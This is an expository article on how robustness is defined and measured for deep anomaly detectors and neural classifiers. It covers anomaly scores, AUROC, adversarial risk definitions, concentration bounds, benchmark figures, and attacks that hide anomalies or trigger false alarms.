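# Definitions of robustness for deep anomaly detectors and for neural networks in general

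## What an anomaly detector computes and what a robustness claim must state

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs, surroundings or training data change. An anomaly detector is a model that picks out unusual inputs, such as fraudulent card payments or scratched parts on a production line. Deep anomaly detectors use neural networks to do this, often where conditions change over time or an attacker may try to avoid detection.

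Researchers use "robust" for several different properties. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) call it an "overloaded term" whose uses range from accuracy on held-out data to resistance to attack. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out that the word is missing from the indexes of three standard machine learning textbooks.

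### From classifier to detector

Most work on robustness concerns supervised classifiers, which are functions $f$ that assign each input $x$ one of $k$ labels. To build one, an engineer collects examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with known labels $y_i$ and picks a loss function, which is large when a prediction is badly wrong. A neural network passes $x$ through a series of layers, each a simple calculation with adjustable weights, and outputs one number per label. Its prediction is the label with the largest number. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss on the examples is low. The engineer then measures the error rate on examples held back from training. This is a good estimate of the error rate in deployment only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

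Anomaly detectors usually have to work without labels. Anomalies are rare, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* that they often accompany critical failures or hazardous events, which makes labelling costly. Anomalies can also differ from each other, so even many examples of one fault may not help detect another. Detectors therefore usually model the normal data and treat departures from the model as suspicious.

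Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, make this exact. Let $\mathbb{P}^+$ be the true distribution of normal data and $p^+$ its density. The anomalies are the points where the density is low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

for some small $\tau$. In most applications nobody knows $p^+$, so the detector works with a substitute, the anomaly score. This is a function $s$ that turns each input into a number, higher for more anomalous inputs. A threshold $t$ turns the number into a verdict: the detector flags $x$ if $s(x) > t$. A normal input that the detector flags is a false alarm, and an anomaly that it fails to flag is a missed anomaly.

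The designer can set the threshold without any anomalies. They compute the scores of the training data, choose an acceptable false alarm rate, say 5%, and put $t$ at the 95th percentile of those scores. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms, while the operator of a system that produces thousands of readings an hour might not.

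The distinction between score and threshold matters for robustness because a change to an input can alter its score without changing the verdict. A threshold can also become outdated while the score still ranks inputs well.

### Three scores

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $\phi_e$ compresses the input to a short code and the decoder $\phi_d$ rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error on normal data, and the same error then serves as the score:

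$$s(x) = \|x - \phi_d(\phi_e(x))\|^2$$

The compression is essential because without it the two networks could copy every input, and every score would be zero. Compression leaves room only for the regularities of normal data, so the networks should reconstruct an anomaly poorly. However, Ruff and colleagues mention in their review that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits can reconstruct an all-black image well, although no digit looks like that.

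Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced a score with no decoder in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Their method, Deep SVDD (short for Deep Support Vector Data Description), uses a network $\phi$ with weights $W$ that maps each input to a point in some output space. Training pulls the points for normal data towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i;W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

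The second term keeps the weights small. After training, with final weights $W^*$, the score is the squared distance to the centre:

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x;W^*) - c\|^2$$

Another version of the method also learns a radius $R$ and lets some training points fall outside the sphere. Subtracting $R^2$ from the score puts the threshold at zero, so a positive score means "anomaly". *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) restates Deep SVDD in this form.

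In the 2018 paper, the centre $c$ is the average output of the untrained network on some training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes training an autoencoder first and using the average of its codes as $c$. Both methods then keep $c$ fixed, because a free centre allows a trivial solution. A network with all weights at zero sends every input to the same point, and the loss is zero if $c$ is that point. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse", and they prove that bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) permit it even with a fixed centre. A collapsed detector cannot identify anomalies because it gives every input the same score, but it is perfectly robust under any definition that requires only stability, since no attack or change of lighting can alter that score.

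The negative log-likelihood stays closest to the definition of an anomaly. The designer fits a density model $p_\theta$ to the normal data and uses

$$s(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

The logarithm preserves the order of the densities and the minus sign reverses it, so rare inputs score high. Some models, such as normalizing flows, can compute $p_\theta$ exactly. A normalizing flow consists of invertible layers. To find the density at $x$, the program runs $x$ backwards through the layers, computes the result's density under a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and corrects for how much each layer stretches or squeezes space.

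A learned density can be high for anomalous inputs. The review describes a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that models trained on small clothing images can systematically assign higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Even the true density can mislead in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions has its greatest density at the origin, but for large $D$ almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from it, which is 100 for $D = 10{,}000$. An input at the origin would get the lowest possible anomaly score even though almost no normal data resembles it.

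### What the training data contain

All three methods treat the training data as normal. How far that is true depends on the setting.

In the clean setting, every training example is normal, so the data come from $\mathbb{P}^+$. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) calls this the one-class setting. It is convenient for theory, but Ruff and colleagues think that in practice one can rarely be certain every example is normal.

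More often the data are unlabelled and may include some anomalies, perhaps because a machine had already begun to wear out while engineers were recording its "normal" operation. The data then come from a mixture

$$\mathbb{P} = (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}^+ + \eta\,\mathbb{P}^-$$

where $\mathbb{P}^-$ is the distribution of anomalies and $\eta$ is the contamination rate. The training procedure may be identical to the clean one. What differs is how much the designer can assume, and tolerance of a positive $\eta$ is a kind of robustness in its own right.

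*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) extends Deep SVDD to training data that includes a few labelled anomalies alongside the normal examples. A normal example still adds its squared distance from the centre to the loss, while a labelled anomaly adds the inverse of its squared distance, so training moves it away from the centre. The task differs from ordinary two-class classification because the known anomalies may not represent the unknown ones. Some older papers instead use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data alone.

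One-class classification methods, such as Deep SVDD, detect anomalies by learning the boundary of the normal region without first estimating a density everywhere. The designer fixes a false alarm rate and looks for the smallest region that keeps false alarms within that rate.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection starts from a classifier with $k$ labelled classes and looks for inputs that belong to none of them, so that the system can decline to classify them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes this task from anomaly detection, which typically uses only normal samples, by its use of labelled categories. Formally, the two problems are similar. If two distributions can both produce a given point, the point alone is not enough to tell which one did. Ruff and colleagues therefore argue that OOD detection reduces to testing whether $x$ lies outside the dense regions of $\mathbb{P}^+$,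 which is anomaly detection with class labels as extra information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also place both problems in a single framework in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

That reduction fits less well once the detector uses a large pretrained model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors based on CLIP, a model that links images and text. The user supplies a list of class names, and any image that fits none of them is out of distribution. The list therefore defines what is normal, regardless of what else the model was trained on. A robustness result carries over from one of these fields to another only if detectors in both are supposed to ignore the same things.

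### A detector on the number line

In a simple one-dimensional example, normal inputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the score is $s(x) = |x|$, and the anomalies lie at $x = 3$ and $x = -3$. This is a simple case of Deep SVDD in which the network returns its input unchanged and the centre is 0. Deep SVDD uses the squared distance to the centre, but using the distance itself keeps the scores in the same order.

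Since $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the score of a normal input is uniform on $[0, 1]$. With plenty of clean training data, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the training scores, 0.95. The detector flags a normal input whenever $|x| > 0.95$, which happens 5% of the time. Every anomaly scores 3, so the detector misses none.

The flagged normal inputs are no rarer than the others, since the density is 1/2 across the whole interval. They are false alarms only because the designer chose a 5% rate. Someone who knew where the anomalies lay could set the threshold at 2 and make no errors, but the designer cannot tell from the training data how far above 1 the threshold could go before the detector missed anomalies.

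A single threshold is a poor basis for comparing detectors, because the right one depends on what each kind of error costs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice. For every possible threshold, plot the share of anomalies that the detector flags against the share of normal inputs that it flags, and take the area under the resulting curve. If $X^-$ is a random anomaly and $X^+$ a random normal input, that area equals

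$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[\,s(X^-) > s(X^+)\,]$$

with ties counting one half. To see why, draw a normal input at random and use its score as the threshold. If scores are continuous, the false alarm rate at that threshold is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so the average share of anomalies above it is the area under the curve. The same average is also the probability that a random anomaly outscores a random normal input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

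In the number line example, AUROC is 1 because 3 exceeds every normal score, but the detector still raises a false alarm on one normal input in twenty. If one input in a thousand is an anomaly, that makes about 50 false alarms for each anomaly detected. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure the false alarm rate at the detector's threshold. Adding 1 to every test score leaves AUROC at 1, but the detector then flags every normal input because its threshold is still 0.95.

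Ruff and colleagues describe the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as the most commonly used measure in anomaly detection, but warn that it can look too optimistic when anomalies are a tiny share of the test set. They recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, unless there is a clear preference for one of the two measures. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies.

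### The four parts of a robustness claim

"Is this detector robust?" has no answer as it stands. Freiesleben and Grote analyse robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The relation holds over a limited domain of changes and up to a tolerance. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D$ with tolerance $\delta$ if

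$$d_T\big(T,\; T_{\,do(M)=m}\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

where $d_T$ measures how far the target has moved and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, as opposed to merely observing it there. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites this as a unified account of the concept.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness with a similar structure, drawing on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems. There, an attack on an input succeeds if the altered input is admissible, lies within a set distance of the original and changes the model's behaviour by at least a set amount.

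In practice, a robustness claim must therefore state what varies, by how much and in what metric, what must stay the same, and how the claim was established. Freiesleben and Grote's definition omits the last item, presumably because it concerns the evidence for robustness rather than robustness itself, but readers of a published claim still need it.

A robustness claim must state whether the test input, the test distribution or the training data varies. In *ROAST* (2026), an attacker alters individual inputs to evade detection. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) covers changes in lighting and camera position that can affect every photograph of a product. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), the training set is contaminated and the test data stay clean. Success in one of these experiments is not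 evidence of success in the others without a further argument.

**The size of the change** means little without a metric. If each of the 784 pixel values in a 28 by 28 grey image shifts by 0.1, the image moves by 0.1 measured by the largest change to any pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), but by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ in Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$). A guarantee for changes "up to 0.5" therefore covers this shift in $\ell_\infty$ but not in $\ell_2$. For training data, the natural measure is the share of contaminated examples. For a changed distribution, it may be a formal distance or only a list of conditions, such as brightness settings. Drenkow and colleagues found that robustness research outside adversarial work lacked clear formal definitions.

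A robustness claim must state **what must stay the same**. For a classifier, this is usually the predicted label or its correctness, and definitions of an adversarial example differ on which. For a detector, it could be the score, the verdict, the false alarm rate or AUROC. Yuan and Wu require "consistent outputs" under attack, which could mean the score or the verdict. On the number line, moving an input from 0.2 to 0.6 triples its score without changing the verdict, while moving one from 0.94 to 0.96 hardly changes the score but sets off an alarm.

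How to measure robustness is open to dispute even for ordinary models. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the common practice of measuring it by accuracy on shifted data lacks a theoretical justification. For anomaly detectors, a stability claim is of little use unless the detector also finds anomalies in unchanged data, because a collapsed detector gives every input the same score, so it is stable but detects nothing.

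**The evidence** can be an attack, an average or a proof. An attack is a search for a harmful change within the budget. A successful attack disproves the claim, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search was weak. For example, *ROAST* states in its limitations section that none of the attacks in its experiments took the detector's anomaly score into account, and that an attacker who did so could reduce the share of attacks that the detector catches.

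Averaging means measuring typical performance under random noise or random transformations. This suits sensor noise and weather, but it is poor evidence of robustness against an opponent. An opponent needs only one harmful change, and a change that turns up once in a million random draws barely affects the average.

A proof of robustness rules out every harmful change in the stated set, including those no attack has found, but it doesn't cover changes outside that set. Many proof methods use a simplified bound on the network's behaviour, so failing to prove robustness doesn't show that a harmful change exists.

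## Small input changes and classifiers: three definitions

A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a slightly altered copy that looks identical to a person. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to these examples in 2014. Researchers measure a classifier's vulnerability by how often a hypothetical opponent, who may change each input by a limited amount, can cause an error.

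### Adversarial risk

Let $\epsilon$ be the perturbation budget, the largest distance by which the opponent may move an input. The inputs within reach of $x$ form a ball, $B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon\}$, where $d$ is the chosen distance. The ordinary risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss. Adversarial risk replaces the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it. In the form given by Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, it is

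$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X)} \ell\big(f(x'), Y\big)\Big]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the probability that the ball around a random input contains at least one point the classifier mislabels. Robust accuracy is one minus that probability. At $\epsilon = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary error rate, and its value never decreases as the ball grows.

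Adversarial risk considers the worst change to each input but averages the results over all inputs. A classifier with an adversarial risk of 30% may be impossible to fool on 70% of inputs.

Another definition sets no budget and instead measures the smallest change an opponent needs to cause an error. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, define the radius of robustness of an input as the largest $r$ such that every change shorter than $r$ leaves the label correct. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has radius zero. Researchers often report the average radius over a test set, but Giraudon and colleagues point out that this average depends heavily on which inputs are in the set. Even a perfect classifier has small radii for inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

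### Three ways to define a failure

The formula above compares the answer on the changed input with $Y$, the label of the original. Other papers make different comparisons. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions. Below, $y(x)$ is the true label of $x$.

| Definition | The changed input $x'$ is a failure if |
|---|---|
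| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne y(x)$ |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne y(x')$ |

Under each definition, the risk at budget $\epsilon$ is the probability that the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a random input contains a failure, and the robustness is the average distance from a random input to the nearest failure.

Prediction change needs no labels, so it is convenient for proofs about a single network. Some of the verification methods that Dreossi and colleagues survey require the network's answer to stay equal to its own earlier answer, and others require it to equal a given label. But under prediction change, a network that gives the same wrong answer for every input counts as perfectly robust, as would a collapsed detector.

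The corrupted-instance definition suits cases where someone wants to know about the original but has only a damaged copy. Suppose a smudge turns a handwritten 1 on a cheque into what anyone would read as a 7. The bank still wants the 1, so a classifier that answers 7 fails under this definition. Under the error-region definition, 7 is correct because the mark is now a 7.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the changed input. It also sensibly gives a perfect classifier zero risk and infinite robustness, since there is no error region to reach when $f$ and $y$ are the same function. The other two definitions can assign that classifier a high risk simply because some inputs lie close to a true boundary. However, Wang and colleagues note that labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable,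 so they use the corrupted-instance definition, as do most experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has three bits. The true label is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has learned "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$", which wrongly requires $x_3$ to be 1 as well. On the input $(1,1,1)$, the model's output and the true label are both 1. The opponent may flip one bit.

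| Flip | New input | Model | Truth | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $(1,1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | failure | failure | failure |
| $x_1$ | $(0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | failure | failure | no failure |

Flipping $x_3$ exposes a real mistake. Flipping $x_1$ changes the true label, and the model's answer changes correctly with it. The first two definitions still count this as a failure because they compare the new answer with an answer for the original input.

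The disagreement can also go the other way. At $(0,1,0)$, the model and the truth both give 0. Flipping $x_1$ changes the truth to 1, but the model still gives 0. Only the error-region definition counts this change, because the model's answer is the same as before and still matches the original label.

If all eight inputs are equally likely, the risk with one flip is exactly 1/2 under all three definitions. Under prediction change and corrupted instance, the vulnerable inputs are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Under error region, they are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Two papers could therefore report the same risk for this model but list different inputs as vulnerable.

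### When the definitions agree

The three definitions agree on an input $x$ under two conditions:

1. The model is right on the original input: $f(x) = y(x)$.
2. No allowed change alters the true label: $y(x') = y(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$.

Together, the conditions imply that $f(x) = y(x) = y(x')$ for every allowed $x'$. The three definitions compare $f(x')$ with $f(x)$, $y(x)$ and $y(x')$ respectively. These three values are equal, so $x'$ is a failure under all three definitions or under none.

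Each condition also does something alone. The first makes prediction change and corrupted instance agree, and the second makes corrupted instance and error region agree. This limits how far the risks can drift apart when the conditions hold for most inputs but not all:

$$|R^{\text{PC}}_\epsilon - R^{\text{CI}}_\epsilon| \le \Pr[f(x) \ne y(x)]$$

$$|R^{\text{CI}}_\epsilon - R^{\text{ER}}_\epsilon| \le \Pr[\text{some } x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \text{ has } y(x') \ne y(x)]$$

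In each line, the two definitions can disagree only on inputs where the relevant condition fails, so their risks differ by at most the share of such inputs. If a classifier has a 5% error rate and the budget is too small to alter any true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal, and the prediction-change risk is within five percentage points of them.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) describes image classification as a natural setting where the definitions coincide. This is a fair approximation when budgets are small and classifiers are accurate. The second condition fails for six of the eight inputs in the three-bit example, so the second inequality is nearly useless there.

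### How far they can diverge

With more variables, the definitions can give very different numbers. Diochnos and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, which are rules like the ones above that output 1 only when every variable on a list is 1. Inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ (the Hamming distance). Let the model's list have $a$ variables and the true list have $b$.

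Under prediction change, the average number of flips needed is exactly

$$\frac{a}{2} + 2^{-a}$$

If the model outputs 0, the opponent must turn every 0 among the model's $a$ variables into a 1, and a random string has $a/2$ zeros there on average. With probability $2^{-a}$ there are no zeros, so the model outputs 1 and one flip is enough to change the answer, which adds the second term.

The corrupted-instance robustness lies between $a/4$ and $a + 1/2$, so it also scales with the length of the model's list. If the model differs from the truth, the error-region robustness lies between $\min(a,b)/16$ and $1 + \min(a,b)$. When the model's list is long and the true rule is short, the model therefore looks robust under the first two definitions but fragile under the third.

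A standard learning algorithm produces this combination. FIND-S starts with all $n$ variables on its list and deletes any variable that is 0 in a training example labelled 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with $n = 100$ and 7,232 training examples, and averaged the results over 500 runs for each of 30 lengths of the true rule. If the true rule has 20 variables, only about one random string in a million satisfies it. The training set almost never contains such a string, so FIND-S keeps all 100 variables.

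The resulting model is almost always right, because both it and the true function almost always output 0. Its robustness is about 50 bit flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition. An opponent who sets the 20 relevant bits to 1 makes the true label 1, but the model still outputs 0 because it also requires 80 irrelevant bits to be 1.

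The same experiment with a second algorithm, which keeps at most eight variables, gave nearly equal values under all three definitions for true rules of 20 variables or more: about four flips, half the number of variables it keeps. The choice of definition therefore also affects comparisons between models. For a 20-variable rule, FIND-S appears about twelve times as robust as the second algorithm under prediction change, but only about two and a half times as robust under error region.

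### A limit for every classifier on random bits

Diochnos and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any classifier and any true labelling, provided the inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits and the classifier already makes some errors. If its error rate is 1%, an opponent who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise it to 50%. For $n = 10{,}000$ that is 117 bits, or 1.2% of the input, which is small compared with the roughly 5,000 positions in which two random strings of that length differ.

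The error region is the set of misclassified strings. The opponent succeeds on every string within $\epsilon$ flips of it, so the opponent's success depends on how much the region grows when those nearby strings are added. A theorem about the hypercube (the set of all $n$-bit strings) shows that, among sets of the same size, Hamming balls grow most slowly. An example of a Hamming ball is the set of all strings with at most $k$ ones. The growth of a ball therefore gives a lower bound on the growth of any error region of the same size.

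The number of ones in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, and for large $n$ it is nearly normal. A ball that contains 1% of all strings must stop 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. To cover half of all strings it has to reach the mean, which takes $2.33 \times \sqrt{n}/2$ flips, or just under $1.17\sqrt{n}$. In general, raising the error from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ takes about

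$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big)$$

flips, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Going from 1% to 99% takes twice as many as going to 50%, about 234 for $n = 10{,}000$.

Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. By the same formula, cutting the initial error from 1% to one in a million raises the number of flips only from about 117 to about 238. The bound uses the error-region definition, so only a classifier with no errors is exempt from it.

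The theorem proves that harmful changes exist, but finding them may be computationally infeasible. It also covers only uniform bits, which don't resemble photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the result, with worse constants, to any "concentrated" distribution, one where most points lie close to any set that contains at least half the probability. This includes every distribution with independent coordinates, where changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates is again enough. They leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this sense.

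### Random noise instead of an opponent

Where changes come from sensor noise and not from an opponent, statistical robustness replaces the maximum in adversarial risk with an average. If $p(x' \mid x)$ is the distribution of noisy versions of $x$, the statistically robust risk of Wang and colleagues is

$$R_{\text{stat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid X)}\,\ell\big(f(x'), Y\big)\Big]$$

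An average cannot exceed a maximum, so this is never larger than adversarial risk when the noise stays within the budget. The gap can be enormous, as a linear classifier shows. Such a classifier adds up the pixel values with a weight on each and picks a label according to whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Suppose each pixel receives independent noise, uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If a correctly classified image lies at Euclidean distance $r$ from the boundary, Giraudon and colleagues show that the probability of an error is at most

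$$\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right)$$

For a 28 by 28 image with $r = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and weights of equal magnitude, the bound is $e^{-12.5}$, so noise causes an error less than four times in a million. An opponent with the same limit per pixel succeeds every time, because the opponent's shifts all add up, while random shifts mostly cancel. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction set by the sign of its weight moves the image $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ towards the boundary, more than five times the distance required.

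The two measures can favor different models. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical scans from different hospitals' machines. Training for adversarial risk might make it impossible to fool on 80% of scans, yet random noise might often cause errors on the other 20%. A network that withstands 95% of random changes overall could be safer for patients, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans. Adversarial risk misses this difference because it counts a ball with one misclassified point the same as a ball full of them.

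Training for statistical robustness also takes less computation. Adding one random noise sample to each training input is often enough, and this takes no longer than ordinary training. Training against worst-case changes is slower because every step includes a search for such changes, and the resulting robustness carries over less well to new data. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues in which a network reached 97% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images.

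### Robust accuracy in 2026

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the standard public comparison for image classifiers. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, so an attack succeeds if the predicted label of the changed image differs from the correct label of the original. It keeps the changes small enough that the true label should stay the same, which is the second agreement condition. If the true label does stay the same, the results are also valid under the error-region definition.

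Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust if all four fail, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Proofs of robustness give lower bounds. The benchmark excludes some kinds of model, including those with random components, because they can make an attack fail without being much more robust.

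The table's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures come from the RobustBench leaderboards as of April 2026. Both datasets contain small photographs, in ten classes for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet row, for larger photographs in a thousand classes, comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and covers a sample of 1,000 images. A budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

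| Benchmark | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained | 79.7% | 62.3% |

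The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Like most models near the top, it gets its robustness from adversarial training, in which each training step searches for harmful input changes and then adjusts the network to withstand them.

The leader's measured risk also depends on the definition. It mislabels 6.3% of the images before any change, and attacks fool it on another 20.0%, so its corrupted-instance risk is 26.3%. If we count only the failures that the attacks found, its prediction-change risk would be between 20.0% and 26.3%, depending on how many of the original wrong answers an attacker could change.

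An upper bound on robust accuracy can fall when someone tries a better attack. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first, but a more specialised attack lowered this to 73.10%. A 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for one small, adversarially trained network design on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

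Robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary models on unchanged inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The robust models were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 on unchanged ImageNet images.

A classifier can have high robust accuracy without drawing the boundaries between classes where people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the pictures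 matched people about half the time, but this is weaker evidence because exactly one of the two models must match each person's choice, which forces the average to 50%. Robust accuracy cannot detect these error-region failures because it covers only the small balls around the test images.

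## Small input changes and anomaly detectors

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Success is harder to define for an anomaly detector. Some papers define robustness as a stable score, others as a stable verdict or a stable ranking of anomalies above normal inputs. A detector can have one of these properties without the others.

### Score, verdict and ranking

As before, $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The score is stable at $x$ with tolerance $\delta$ if

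$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} |s(x') - s(x)| \le \delta$$

In *ARTA*, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) argue for this property in systems that monitor many sensors, where a brief sensor fault can otherwise make the score jump. If the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, every input meets the condition with $\delta = L\epsilon$.

The verdict is stable at $x$ if no allowed change moves the score across the threshold:

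$$s(x') > t \iff s(x) > t \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)$$

Ranking concerns pairs of inputs. AUROC under attack is the probability that a random anomaly still outscores a random normal input after an opponent has lowered the anomaly's score and raised the normal input's score as far as the budget allows:

$$\text{AUROC}_\epsilon = \Pr\Big[\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^-)} s(x') > \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^+)} s(x')\Big]$$

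with ties counting one half.

If no score can change by more than $\delta$, the verdict stays the same wherever the score is more than $\delta$ from the threshold. An anomaly also still scores higher than a normal input if its score started more than $2\delta$ higher. The value of $\delta$ means little by itself, though, because multiplying every score and the threshold by 1,000 makes $\delta$ 1,000 times larger without changing any verdict or the AUROC.

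The number line detector shows how the properties differ. Its normal inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, its anomalies are at 3 and $-3$, and its threshold on the score $|x|$ is 0.95. With a budget of 0.5, an opponent can move an anomaly from 3 to 2.5, which lowers its score by 0.5 without changing the verdict. A tiny change to a normal input just below the threshold is enough to set off an alarm.

No score in the whole distribution moves by more than 0.5, so the score is stable with that tolerance. The verdict is unstable for the 55% of normal inputs with $|x| > 0.45$. An opponent can push those between 0.45 and 0.95 over the threshold and pull those above 0.95 back under it. Every anomaly still ranks above every normal input, because under attack normal inputs score at most 1.5 and anomalies score at least 2.5. AUROC under attack is therefore still 1.

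### Hiding anomalies and causing false alarms

A fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to look normal. A saboteur might prefer to set off so many false alarms that the operators stop responding to them. Two different error rates measure the success of these attacks:

$$\text{false alarms: } \Pr\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^+)} s(x') > t\Big] \qquad \text{missed anomalies: } \Pr\Big[\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^-)} s(x') \le t\Big]$$

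Both formulas define the correct verdict by whether the original input was normal or anomalous, which assumes that the change has not turned one into the other.

On the number line with budget 0.5, worst-case false alarms rise from 5% to 55%, while the detector still catches every anomaly. A paper that tested only hidden anomalies would report perfect robustness. Raising the threshold by the size of the budget, to 1.45, brings worst-case false alarms back to 5%. The detector still misses no anomalies here, but it would miss some if they were closer to the normal data.

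*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020), an early study of attacks on detectors, covers only attacks that make anomalies look normal. It uses sensor data from an industrial testbed, where the anomalies were periods of controlled physical attack, and the adversary alters the readings from those periods.

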